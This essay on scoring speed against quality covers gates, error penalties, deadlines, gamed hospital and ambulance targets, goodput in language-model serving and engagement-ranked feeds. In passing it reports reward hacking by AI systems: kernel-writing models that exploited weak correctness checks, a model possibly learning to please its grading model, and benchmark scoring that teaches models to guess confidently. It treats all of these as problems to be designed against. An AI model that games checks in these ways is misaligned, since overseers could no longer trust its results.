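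Like the rate score, this formula can still rank mediocre output above good output that took longer. A prediction of quality 0.6 within budget would score higher than the 40-token one above. The team therefore added rank protection, which weakens the length discount when the discount would reverse a clear difference in quality. If that isn't enough, the group's rewards depend on quality alone. A prediction that fails the gate earns *Q* with no discount, or −1 for a serious fault, so the model can still learn from groups in which nothing passes.

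The arms are cumulative, so the table doesn't show what each change would achieve by itself. Two of the steps also changed more than one thing. The report calls the gate the essential safeguard, but the gate was added in the same step as the one-sided budget, and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a one-sided budget can prevent much of the damage even without a gate. The last step, which brought the largest gain in quality after the recovery from the ungated penalty, added both the multiplicative discount and rank protection.

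The quality figures also call for some caution. They come partly from the same language model whose marks guided the training, so some of the gain could be skill at scoring well with that model. The team hid the length of the reasoning from the grading model, froze its instructions before the main comparison, and planned human checks and deliberate attempts to fool it. The final figures have no error margins. The nine-point gap between the ungated penalty and the first gated design is unlikely to be noise, but half-point gaps between neighbouring arms could be.

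### Where gates fail

A gate that rewards only speed above its threshold gives a system no reason to exceed that threshold. If Steady could trade accuracy for time smoothly, an 85% gate of this kind would drive its accuracy from 90% down to 85%. Su and Cardie's training shows this tendency, since accuracy hovered around the reference level and any surplus raised the penalty on length. A designer should therefore set the threshold at the quality they want, not the lowest they would tolerate. Keeping quality in the score above the gate, as the full RecGPT-Mobile design does, also preserves some incentive to improve.

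The sharp cut-off makes measurement errors important. If the gate requires 85 right answers on a sample of 100 questions, Steady will fail about 4% of the time by chance, and a system that is right only 80% of the time will pass about 13% of the time. If an optimiser tries 20 such systems, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. A larger sample helps, as does testing the winner again on new questions.

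The test may be too weak, like the correctness checks that the kernel-writing models exploited until researchers added hidden tests. A gate increases the reward for exploiting such a weakness, because everything that passes then competes on speed, and fake work is usually faster than real work. A gate that tested only fluency, for example, would have passed many of the ungated RecGPT-Mobile model's predictions, which read like plausible searches but had little to do with the shopper. They scored 0.81 for expression but only 0.39 for being grounded in the shopper's behaviour, while the model trained on quality alone scored 0.76 on both.

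Bad output that passes the quality gate can also tighten the limit for everything else. RecGPT-Mobile bases its length budget on the predictions that pass, so a short, lucky guess lowers the budget for careful predictions. It sets the threshold to keep bad predictions out even if that means rejecting some good ones, since a rejected prediction is only left out of the length comparison.

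## The price of a wrong answer

A quality gate usually scores a failed answer zero, the same as no answer, so guessing carries no penalty. A system with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 if it guesses and gets 0 if it gives no answer, so training will favour guessing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that giving no credit for "I don't know" helps to explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no such credit. The tenth used a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still favour a passable answer with invented facts over "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, and developers tune their models to do well on them.

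### Setting a confidence threshold

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *m* points and declining to answer scores 0. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *m* × (1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *m* ÷ (1 + *m*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *c*, the designer sets

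*m* = *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

The table shows the penalty for several thresholds, and what each of the three policies averages if it answers every question:

| Threshold *c* | Penalty *m* | Quick | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 9 | −4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 99 | −49 | −9 | −2 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but by their formula it is 3.) These averages equal (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), which is the earlier formula for quality above guessing with *c* in place of the guessing rate. The penalty therefore raises the accuracy that scores zero to whatever level the designer considers worthless.

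At a threshold of 90%, Steady averages 0, the same score it would get by declining every question. But if it is always right on 80 of every 100 questions and right half the time on the other 20, and it can identify those 20, declining them raises its average to 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. They would do this in established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a few separate tests for made-up facts would have little influence among all the others. If the penalty is secret, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. If it is stated, the model does best at any threshold by answering whenever its confidence exceeds that threshold. Testers can also vary the threshold and check whether the model's error rate changes accordingly.

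The scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and it depends on accurate marking. If the marker passes half of all wrong answers, a nominal threshold of 90% is really 80%. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because harm varies between tasks and users. That is a fair point about public tests, but someone designing a score for one particular service can't so easily avoid asking how much harm an error does.

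### Errors per minute

A penalty for errors doesn't reward speed, and Slow has the highest score in every row of the table. Dividing by time brings speed back in:

score = correct answers per minute − *k* × wrong answers per minute

*k* is the number of correct answers that one error cancels. With *k* = 0, the score is correct answers per minute, the measure on which Quick won earlier.

| *k* | Quick | Steady | Slow |
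|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 13.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 5 | −120 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | −270 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

Quick is best when *k* is below about 0.58, Steady from there to about 5.8, and Slow from there to about 32. Above that, even Slow does more harm than good, so the system should not answer.

The designer therefore has to estimate what an error costs. A rough estimate is often enough, since Steady scores best over a tenfold range of costs. Estimating is much harder when a few errors account for most of the total cost. Suppose a right answer is worth £2, and 99 errors in 100 cost £2 to put right, but the hundredth costs £1,000. The average error costs about £12, so *k* is about 6 and Slow should score best. A designer who examined 50 errors would have a 61% chance of seeing only £2 errors, and would in that case set *k* at 1 and choose Steady.

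### Points for the time left

Maris and van der Maas (2012), in *Speed-Accuracy Response Models*, analyse the rule mentioned earlier that adds the time left for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Under this signed residual time rule, an answer after *t* seconds with a limit of *d* seconds earns on average

(2*p* − 1) × (*d* − *t*)

With a 12-second limit, Quick averages 0 × 11 = 0, Steady 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and Slow 0.94 × 2 = 1.9.

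The rule penalizes fast errors most. On a question with four options, a random guess after one second loses 5.5 points on average, while a guess just before the limit loses almost nothing. The rule also limits how long a system should think. A system that is 90% sure after 4 seconds should take another second only if that would make it about 96% sure. A longer time limit reduces the effect of each second on the score, and Slow scores higher than Steady once the limit exceeds 44 seconds.

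An error always cancels one right answer given equally fast, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Where errors do more harm than that, a designer could multiply the points lost for each error by *k*. With *k* = 9 and a 12-second limit, Steady would average 0 and Slow 1.4.

Maris and van der Maas intended the rule to measure people's ability. They derived a statistical model in which a person's total score contains all the information about ability that the answers and times provide. The children's practice software described earlier has a 20-second limit. If two children both got 90% of its yes/no questions right, one taking 4 seconds per question and the other 10, they would average 12.8 and 8 points per question.

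The slower child may not be less able. *Accounting for individual differences in speed* notes that the rule assumes fast correct answers show more ability than slow ones, and adapts it for people who simply work at different speeds. This objection matters less for an objective function, because the designer usually wants faster answers for their own sake.

### A contest with heavy penalties

SV-COMP is a contest for tools that check whether a computer program meets a specification, such as never using memory incorrectly. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes its 15th edition. A tool can report that the program meets the specification ("true"), that it doesn't ("false"), or that the tool couldn't decide ("unknown"). SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* sets these marks:

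| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Beyer, in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, lists the same marks for 2024 and notes that they had not changed since 2021.

A wrong verdict loses 16 times as many points as a right one earns, so a tool should expect to gain from giving either verdict only if its confidence exceeds 16 ÷ 17, or 94.1%. A correct "true" earns more than a correct "false" because proving that a program has no fault is usually harder than finding one. The organisers wanted random answers to score below zero in total and didn't want one right answer to make up for a wrong one. A penalty slightly larger than the reward would achieve both, so a ratio of 16 reflects a much stronger aversion to errors. Scored per minute with *k* = 16, Steady would get −10.5 and Slow 2.9.

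Speed has only a small role. Each run is limited to 15 minutes of processor time, and a tool that exceeds the limit scores zero, the same as for "unknown". Otherwise, time only breaks ties in points, so developers have little reason to make a tool rush an uncertain verdict.

Even a heavy penalty for wrong answers wouldn't prevent a tool from recognising a test program and returning a stored answer. SV-COMP therefore bans tools from identifying programs by their names or comments, and the organisers may change names in the code. In most categories, a right verdict earns points only if a separate program confirms the tool's evidence for it.

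### How often language models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains and declining to answer scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero.

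The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

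| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later rise to 59% may not be a real change, because Artificial Analysis revised the questions in late October.

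A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing too much. Suppose it faces 100 questions, answers 80 with 75% confidence in each, and declines the rest. If it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, even though every answer was worth giving under the test's scoring rule.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In a ranking that Artificial Analysis published before the latest releases, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an overall score of 43. That score implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of around 73%.

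The company's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated failures a weight of 5%. With this combination, the confidence above which one more guess would raise the index depends on the model. The threshold is about 77% for the model in the example above and about 43% for a weaker model with 30% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate. A developer tuning a model for the index would have to work this out, which is the kind of hidden penalty that Kalai and colleagues want to avoid.

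### When saying nothing is free

A system can also learn to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes/no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was right or even present. They then tested the model on 320 other questions:

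| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. The model may have kept its legal knowledge, but the 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, the model got one of its five answers right.

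The experiment is weaker evidence that the model learned to prefer not answering than it first appears. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and its output was limited to 256 tokens. By the end of training, its responses filled that limit, which may have cut many of them off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned preference without a longer limit. They also used only one model and one training run, and they penalized wrong answers no more than missing ones.

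They suggest adding a reward for correct answers or a penalty for missing ones, and asking for the answer first. The reward for correctness would have to be large, at least about 2 points, to make a short, correct answer competitive. By their estimate, a bare "yes" scored that much less than the long responses typical of late training.

Penalties for errors can make this kind of collapse look like progress. Before training, the model got 160 questions right and 128 wrong; afterwards, it got 23 right and 12 wrong. Its score falls from 32 to 11 if each error cancels one right answer, but rises from −96 to −1 if each error cancels two. Any penalty above about 1.2 right answers per error ranks the trained model higher. That ranking may be correct if errors do that much harm, because 44% of the original model's answers were wrong. But a designer who looked only at the score could think the model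 had become more skilled when it had mostly stopped answering, so the share of questions answered is worth tracking too.

A heavy penalty can also keep a system from improving. If answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence, a system whose accuracy on a kind of question rises from 60% to 70% still scores best by declining. In the training recipe described earlier, a group of responses that all decline gets identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from it.

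One way out is to charge for declining. If declining costs *a* points, answering pays when confidence exceeds

(*m* − *a*) ÷ (1 + *m*)

With an error penalty of 3, raising *a* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. The value of *a* should reflect the harm a missing answer does, such as the time lost by the person who then has to deal with the question. If the designer sets *a* as high as the error penalty, the threshold drops to zero and guessing is again always worthwhile.

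## Deadlines and late penalties

A bid that arrives after an auction closes is worthless, while a monthly report that arrives a day late usually loses little value. Engineers describe how lateness affects value with a time-utility function, which gives the value of a result for every possible completion time. *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems* (Jensen, Locke and Tokuda, 1985) introduced the idea to other researchers as "time/value functions". According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Jensen had already devised a scheduler based on such functions for a radar in the 1970s, but the radar never used it.

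The simplest time-utility function is a hard deadline. If the deadline is five seconds, Quick and Steady answer every question on time and Slow answers none on time. If only answers that are both on time and right count, Quick scores 0.5, Steady 0.9 and Slow 0. If the deadline is three seconds, Quick scores highest on both measures, because Steady always takes four seconds.

Other shapes treat Steady's extra second differently. The table multiplies each policy's accuracy by the value of an answer at that time, with a deadline *D* of 3 seconds, a grace period *G* of 10 seconds, a lifetime *Z* of 20 seconds and a late value *r* of 0.6:

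| Shape | Value of a right answer after *t* seconds | Quick | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | 1 up to *D*, then 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Grace period | 1 up to *D*, then 1 − (*t* − *D*) ÷ *G*, never below 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Steady decline | 1 − *t* ÷ *Z*, never below 0 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Sudden drop | 1 up to *D*, then *r* | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Slow wins under the sudden drop because an answer that is already late loses nothing more by taking another six seconds.

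### What an on-time share rewards

Many organisations report only the share of jobs that finish within a limit. This score gives no credit for finishing early. If working more slowly saves money or effort, a system does best by using nearly all the time allowed. It also gains most by hurrying the jobs that would otherwise finish slightly late. Both responses make completion times bunch just inside the limit, but only slowing down makes anyone wait longer.

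A question that has missed its deadline can no longer add to the score, but answering it still takes up capacity. Suppose a system needs four seconds per question, receives a question every four seconds and has a five-second deadline. It keeps up until a fault stops it for two seconds. From then on, every answer comes six seconds after its question arrives, so none is on time. Skipping one question clears the backlog and puts all the others back on time. The skipped question would have been late anyway, so skipping it doesn't lower this score.

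The score also depends on recorded time, which staff may be able to change more easily than the actual time. They can start the clock late, stop it early (as when a courier scans a parcel as delivered before reaching the door) or move a slow job into a category with no time limit.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

From 1996, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target had little force until 2002, when it became a main part of a published star rating. Chief executives whose services received no stars risked losing their jobs.

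Recorded performance then improved sharply. Some services had reached only 40% of these calls in time in 1999–2000, but by the end of 2002–03 even the worst reached nearly 70%, according to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*. But inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some of their times. The number of responses normally falls gradually from one minute to the next, but in some services it spiked at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, which suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time.

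According to Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, inspectors estimated that altering response times had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, even in the most dramatic cases, compared with improvements of up to 20%. Wales and Scotland had the same eight-minute target without star ratings, and in the mid-2000s they reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time, though Scotland had until 2007–08 to meet the target. The ratings therefore probably made English ambulances faster.

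Other kinds of redefinition are harder to measure. The share of emergency calls that services put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and services also differed in when they started timing their responses. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and the share that ambulances reached within eight minutes hardly changed.

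The benefit to patients is less clear. Bevan and Hamblin cite Scottish data on people whose hearts had stopped and who were reached by an ambulance within 14 minutes. Only 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. A faster response helps these patients on either side of the eight-minute limit, but the target gave no credit for cutting a response from eight minutes to five, or from twelve to nine.

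A national review later changed the ambulance response target to seven minutes and decided that the clock would stop only when the right kind of vehicle arrived, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Under the old system, patients not in immediate need had no target, and some waited several hours.

### Four hours in an emergency department

English hospitals also had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood again found reasons to doubt some of the improvement. In 2004–05, hospitals recorded 96% of patients as leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said that they had, though some may have misremembered. Departures peaked at four hours, though less sharply than ambulance responses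 did at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured against the target.

A separate target for new eye-clinic appointments did more obvious harm. One major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

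Later research suggests that the four-hour target saved lives despite the gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes, then used it to estimate how many would have left at each time in between without the target. They needed this estimate because they had no reliable records from before the target and no English hospitals without it for comparison.

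The actual figures had a large spike at four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whose departure moved from after the limit to before it. They then compared what happened to patients who left between three and four hours with what the curve predicted for the same mix of patients:

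| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Admission to a hospital ward | up 12% |
| Total cost of care over 30 days | up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 14% (0.4 percentage points) |
| Deaths within a year | down 3% |

Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to meet the deadline, since these patients received little additional treatment on the wards. The shorter waits are the more likely reason for the fall in deaths, because deaths fell most for the diagnoses whose waits had shortened most, and differences in extra admissions didn't explain differences in deaths. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), also gives the reductions of 21 minutes in waits and 14% in deaths.

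These estimates assume that the patients doctors hurried were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. The two groups had similar ages and predicted death rates. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The method also assumes that the target didn't affect people who left within three hours, so it would miss any harm to them. Several checks found no sign that doctors had taken time from these patients. Finally, the method holds staffing and equipment fixed, so it measures the effect of the incentive at four hours, not the effect of everything hospitals changed to meet the target.

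A study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 also found a higher risk of death among those who waited more than five hours for admission. There was one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. An association like this can't fully separate the effect of waiting from that of illness or crowding. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) used the study to argue against NHS England's plan to abolish the four-hour target. Researchers who followed 16 Australian hospitals found that four-hour targets reduced overcrowding, but it remained unclear whether they reduced deaths, according to Open Forum.

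The four-hour limit may have worked better than most hard limits because it fell shortly before delay became dangerous. Hurrying a patient who would have waited five hours can therefore help that patient, even if it produces a suspicious-looking spike. The eight-minute ambulance limit lacked this advantage for people in cardiac arrest, because their chances of survival were already falling well before eight minutes.

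### Goodput in language-model services

Companies that run language models also typically set time limits for their users' requests. The model processes the whole prompt before producing the answer one token at a time, and there is one limit for the wait before the first token and another for the average time per token after that. Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet both limits, a definition that *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) takes from Zhong and colleagues (2024). It counts every request that meets the limits, even if the answer is wrong.

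Goodput rewards a service for abandoning late requests, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*. Once a request's first token is late, the request can no longer count, so the service can raise its goodput by giving the capacity to other requests. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) call this the "discard-or-postpone trick" in *ProServe*.

Some services limit each gap between tokens instead of the average gap. That creates an incentive to hold back finished tokens, because sending one early brings forward the deadline for the next. Wang, Li and colleagues showed that a service could shrink its longest gaps by storing tokens and releasing them at a steady pace. This delayed most of the text and did not change how long users waited with nothing to read.

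A high on-time share can also hide poor service for a minority. Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, found that serving short requests first meets more deadlines under heavy load but starves requests with long prompts. They therefore sort requests into six bands by prompt length and calculate

fairness = (sum of the bands' on-time shares)² ÷ (6 × sum of their squares)

If every request in the shortest 95% is on time and every longer one is late, the overall on-time share is 95%, but no request in the two longest bands is on time and fairness is only 0.67 out of 1. Adnan and colleagues' scheduler first serves requests that can still meet their limit, then serves late ones, starting with the least late, and never drops them. In simulations based on real traffic, its goodput was 1.8 times that of an existing scheduler designed around deadlines, so keeping late requests need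 not lower goodput.

Huang and colleagues propose a smoother score that gives credit for each token separately. Token *i* earns credit if it arrives before

limit for the first token + (*i* − 1) × time allowed per token

These deadlines don't move when an earlier token arrives early or late, so a service gains nothing by holding tokens back. An answer that starts late can also earn credit for its later tokens if it catches up. Suppose the limits are 1 second for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one, and the service produces a token every 0.05 seconds. If the first token is 5 seconds late, the answer catches up after about 100 tokens. A 300-token answer would still earn about two-thirds of its credit, but a 60-token answer would earn none. Huang and colleagues say their score discourages dropping requests, but a service still has an incentive to drop late requests with short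 answers.

Wang, Li and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for waiting:

benefit = number of tokens − α × *f*(longest delay)

The delay is how far the text falls behind the user's reading speed. The function *f* converts the delay into a penalty, and α sets the penalty's weight. A pause adds no penalty if the user still has text to read. With α = 5 and *f* equal to the delay in seconds, a 100-token answer that falls 30 seconds behind has a benefit of 100 − 5 × 30 = −50. If a dropped request scores zero, dropping this one would raise the total by 50.

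The choice of score doesn't always change which scheduler looks best. *VelServe* (2026) re-scored its main experiments with a looser rule that checked only the first and last tokens and so didn't penalize pauses in between. Its own scheduler stayed ahead in all six combinations of model and workload.

### Softer deadlines and the age of unfinished work

To see how the remedies differ, suppose 100 questions arrive after the two-second fault begins in the earlier queue. The system can answer all of them in order, leave one until the end, or never answer that one.

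| Score | All in order | One left until the end | One never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share finished within 5 seconds | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Average value with a 10-second grace period | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 99th-percentile time of finished questions | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Total waiting time after 404 seconds, including unfinished questions | 600 seconds | 800 seconds | 800 seconds and rising |

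A grace period makes dropping a question less worthwhile. Under the hard deadline, dropping one raises the score if it gets even one other question finished on time. With the grace period, dropping one loses 0.9 and gains 0.1 for each question behind it, so it raises the score only if more than nine others benefit. Here 99 others benefit, so dropping one question is the right choice if the formula reflects how much the delay matters to users. But the designer has to know roughly how fast the value of a late answer falls, and once it reaches zero there is again no reason to finish.

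A tail percentile is the time within which a large share of jobs, such as 99%, finish. It shows slow cases that an average would hide. However, requiring the 99th percentile to be under five seconds is the same as requiring 99% of jobs to finish within five seconds, so the slowest 1% can still wait indefinitely. If the percentile covers only finished jobs, a system can also improve it by dropping slow ones.

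Tail percentiles can mislead in testing too. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) warns against load tests that send a new request only after an earlier one finishes. An overloaded system then receives less work, so its slowest response times look healthy. Sending requests on a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast the system responds avoids this problem.

Counting the age of unfinished jobs removes the incentive to abandon them, because an open job adds to the total every second. Of the scores in the table, only this one favours answering everyone in order. It can still favour short jobs over long ones, since finishing many short jobs quickly keeps the total down. Squaring each wait before adding them up gives long waits more weight. Lower scores are better, and answering in order then scores 3,600, while leaving one question until the end scores about 165,000. Squaring would be too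 severe if one person's long wait did less harm than many short delays.

None of these scores can correct a false start time or a job that staff have wrongly marked as finished. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often crews restart patients' hearts. If recorded response times improve and that figure doesn't, someone should check how the service achieved the faster times.

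## Ranking systems trained on clicks and watch time

Search engines and social media feeds rarely have a measure of success as clear as patient survival, which hospitals and ambulance services can compare with their response times. If a feed wastes someone's evenings, the company may not find out until that person stops visiting, and by then it has shown them thousands of items. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that an aim such as keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show next. Companies therefore rank mostly by what people are likely to do in the next few seconds or minutes.

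### From predicted actions to one score

These ranking systems usually score items with a weighted sum. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the version that Twitter released in 2023. For each post, a model estimates the probability that a user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks posts by their totals, highest first.

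Twitter, now called X, published newer weights in August 2026. The table applies some of them, as listed in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, to two posts that one user might see. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo essay | Provocative remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
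| Report | −234 | 0% | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.077** | **0.142** |

The remark scores higher than the photo essay, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it and twice as likely to reject it. Expected replies add 0.25 to the remark's score, and everything else combined lowers it. If the weight on replies were below about 3.4, the photo essay would score higher.

The weights apply to predictions of what one user will do, not to counts of what other people have done. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, therefore rejects the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight to affect the ranking because their predicted probability is usually tiny. The full formula combines about 60 predictions. X then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

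Quick signals dominate these formulas partly because there are so many of them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), described below, recorded 31,536 views of posts but only 961 analysable likes, reposts and replies. That is about three for every 100 views, whereas every view produces a viewing time. Explicit complaints are harder to collect. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the site had a "Not interested" button.

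Quick signals are also easier to trace to a cause. A click arrives within seconds and is tied to one item, but if a user leaves after six months, nobody can tell which of the thousands of posts they saw led them to leave.

### A fault that made Bing look better

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one group of users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bug looked like a success because Bing's executives were trying to raise the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search.

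People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because these had become more relevant than the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

They then split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

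A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in an experiment, because the experimenter decides how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous. Kohavi and colleagues recommend raising sessions per user instead, because satisfied people come back more often.

Suppose someone normally uses Bing for 10 sessions a month, with two queries in each. After a harmful change, they need an average of 2.5 queries per session and use Bing for only nine sessions. Their monthly queries rise from 20 to 22.5, but their sessions fall by 10%.

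Sessions per user can also mislead, because someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session. The measure may also respond slowly to a change, since people need time to lose a habit. For several of Bing's key measures, running an experiment longer didn't make the estimated effect more precise. The next section covers how to choose between measures on statistical grounds.

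Revenue can also rise for good reasons. Kohavi's later book, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, enough to set off an alarm meant to catch errors. The increase was real, and the change didn't significantly harm the main measures of user experience. Bing couldn't have distinguished this change from the bug by revenue alone. According to the book's first chapter, Bing judges experiments by a combination of revenue, sessions per user and several other measures.

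Amazon took longer to discover a similar problem. Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer, recalled on his blog that pop-up advertisements won the company's experiments because they raised short-term revenue (glinden, 2012). The ads stayed on the site for months, until his team could show that they were reducing both customer satisfaction and long-term revenue.

### Slow pages and short visits

Response time is reasonable to include in a search engine's objective function because speed matters a great deal to users. Kohavi and colleagues cite research from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds dramatically harmed revenue and user experience.

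Click counts can hide the harm from a delay. When someone clicks on a link, the browser has to send a record of the click before it moves to the next page, and some records get lost. Until March 2010, several Microsoft sites made users wait for the record to go through, which delayed each click by about 0.4 seconds on average. In one experiment, Microsoft added code that slightly delayed each click on a search result, and the number of recorded clicks went up because browsers had more time to send their records. A team that judged the change by clicks would have concluded that people preferred the slower version.

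The time a person spends on a search is harder to interpret than the time the page takes to load. Someone who searches once and leaves after ten seconds may have found the answer at the top of the page or may have given up. Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to fall only if the user completes the task, which is a quality gate in the sense used earlier. But a search engine can't easily observe whether the user has completed the task. Without that information, a system could minimise queries or visit length by driving people away, or maximise them by making answers harder to find.

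### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Video sites usually try to increase the time users spend, not reduce it. YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and preview images. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, first for suggested videos in March and then for search in the autumn. YouTube said its search experiment led to "less clicking, more watching".

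Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that two explanations for YouTube's switch to watch time are compatible. One is that watch time is a better sign of quality, because people tend to abandon a video that doesn't deliver what its title promised. The other is that watch time brings in more money, because longer viewing creates more opportunities to show advertisements. The company gave both reasons at the time. YouTube (2012) told video makers that the focus on watch time improved audience engagement and gave them more opportunities to earn revenue. In another post, the company compared its audience's viewing with the hours households spent watching television and said it had a lot of growing to do.

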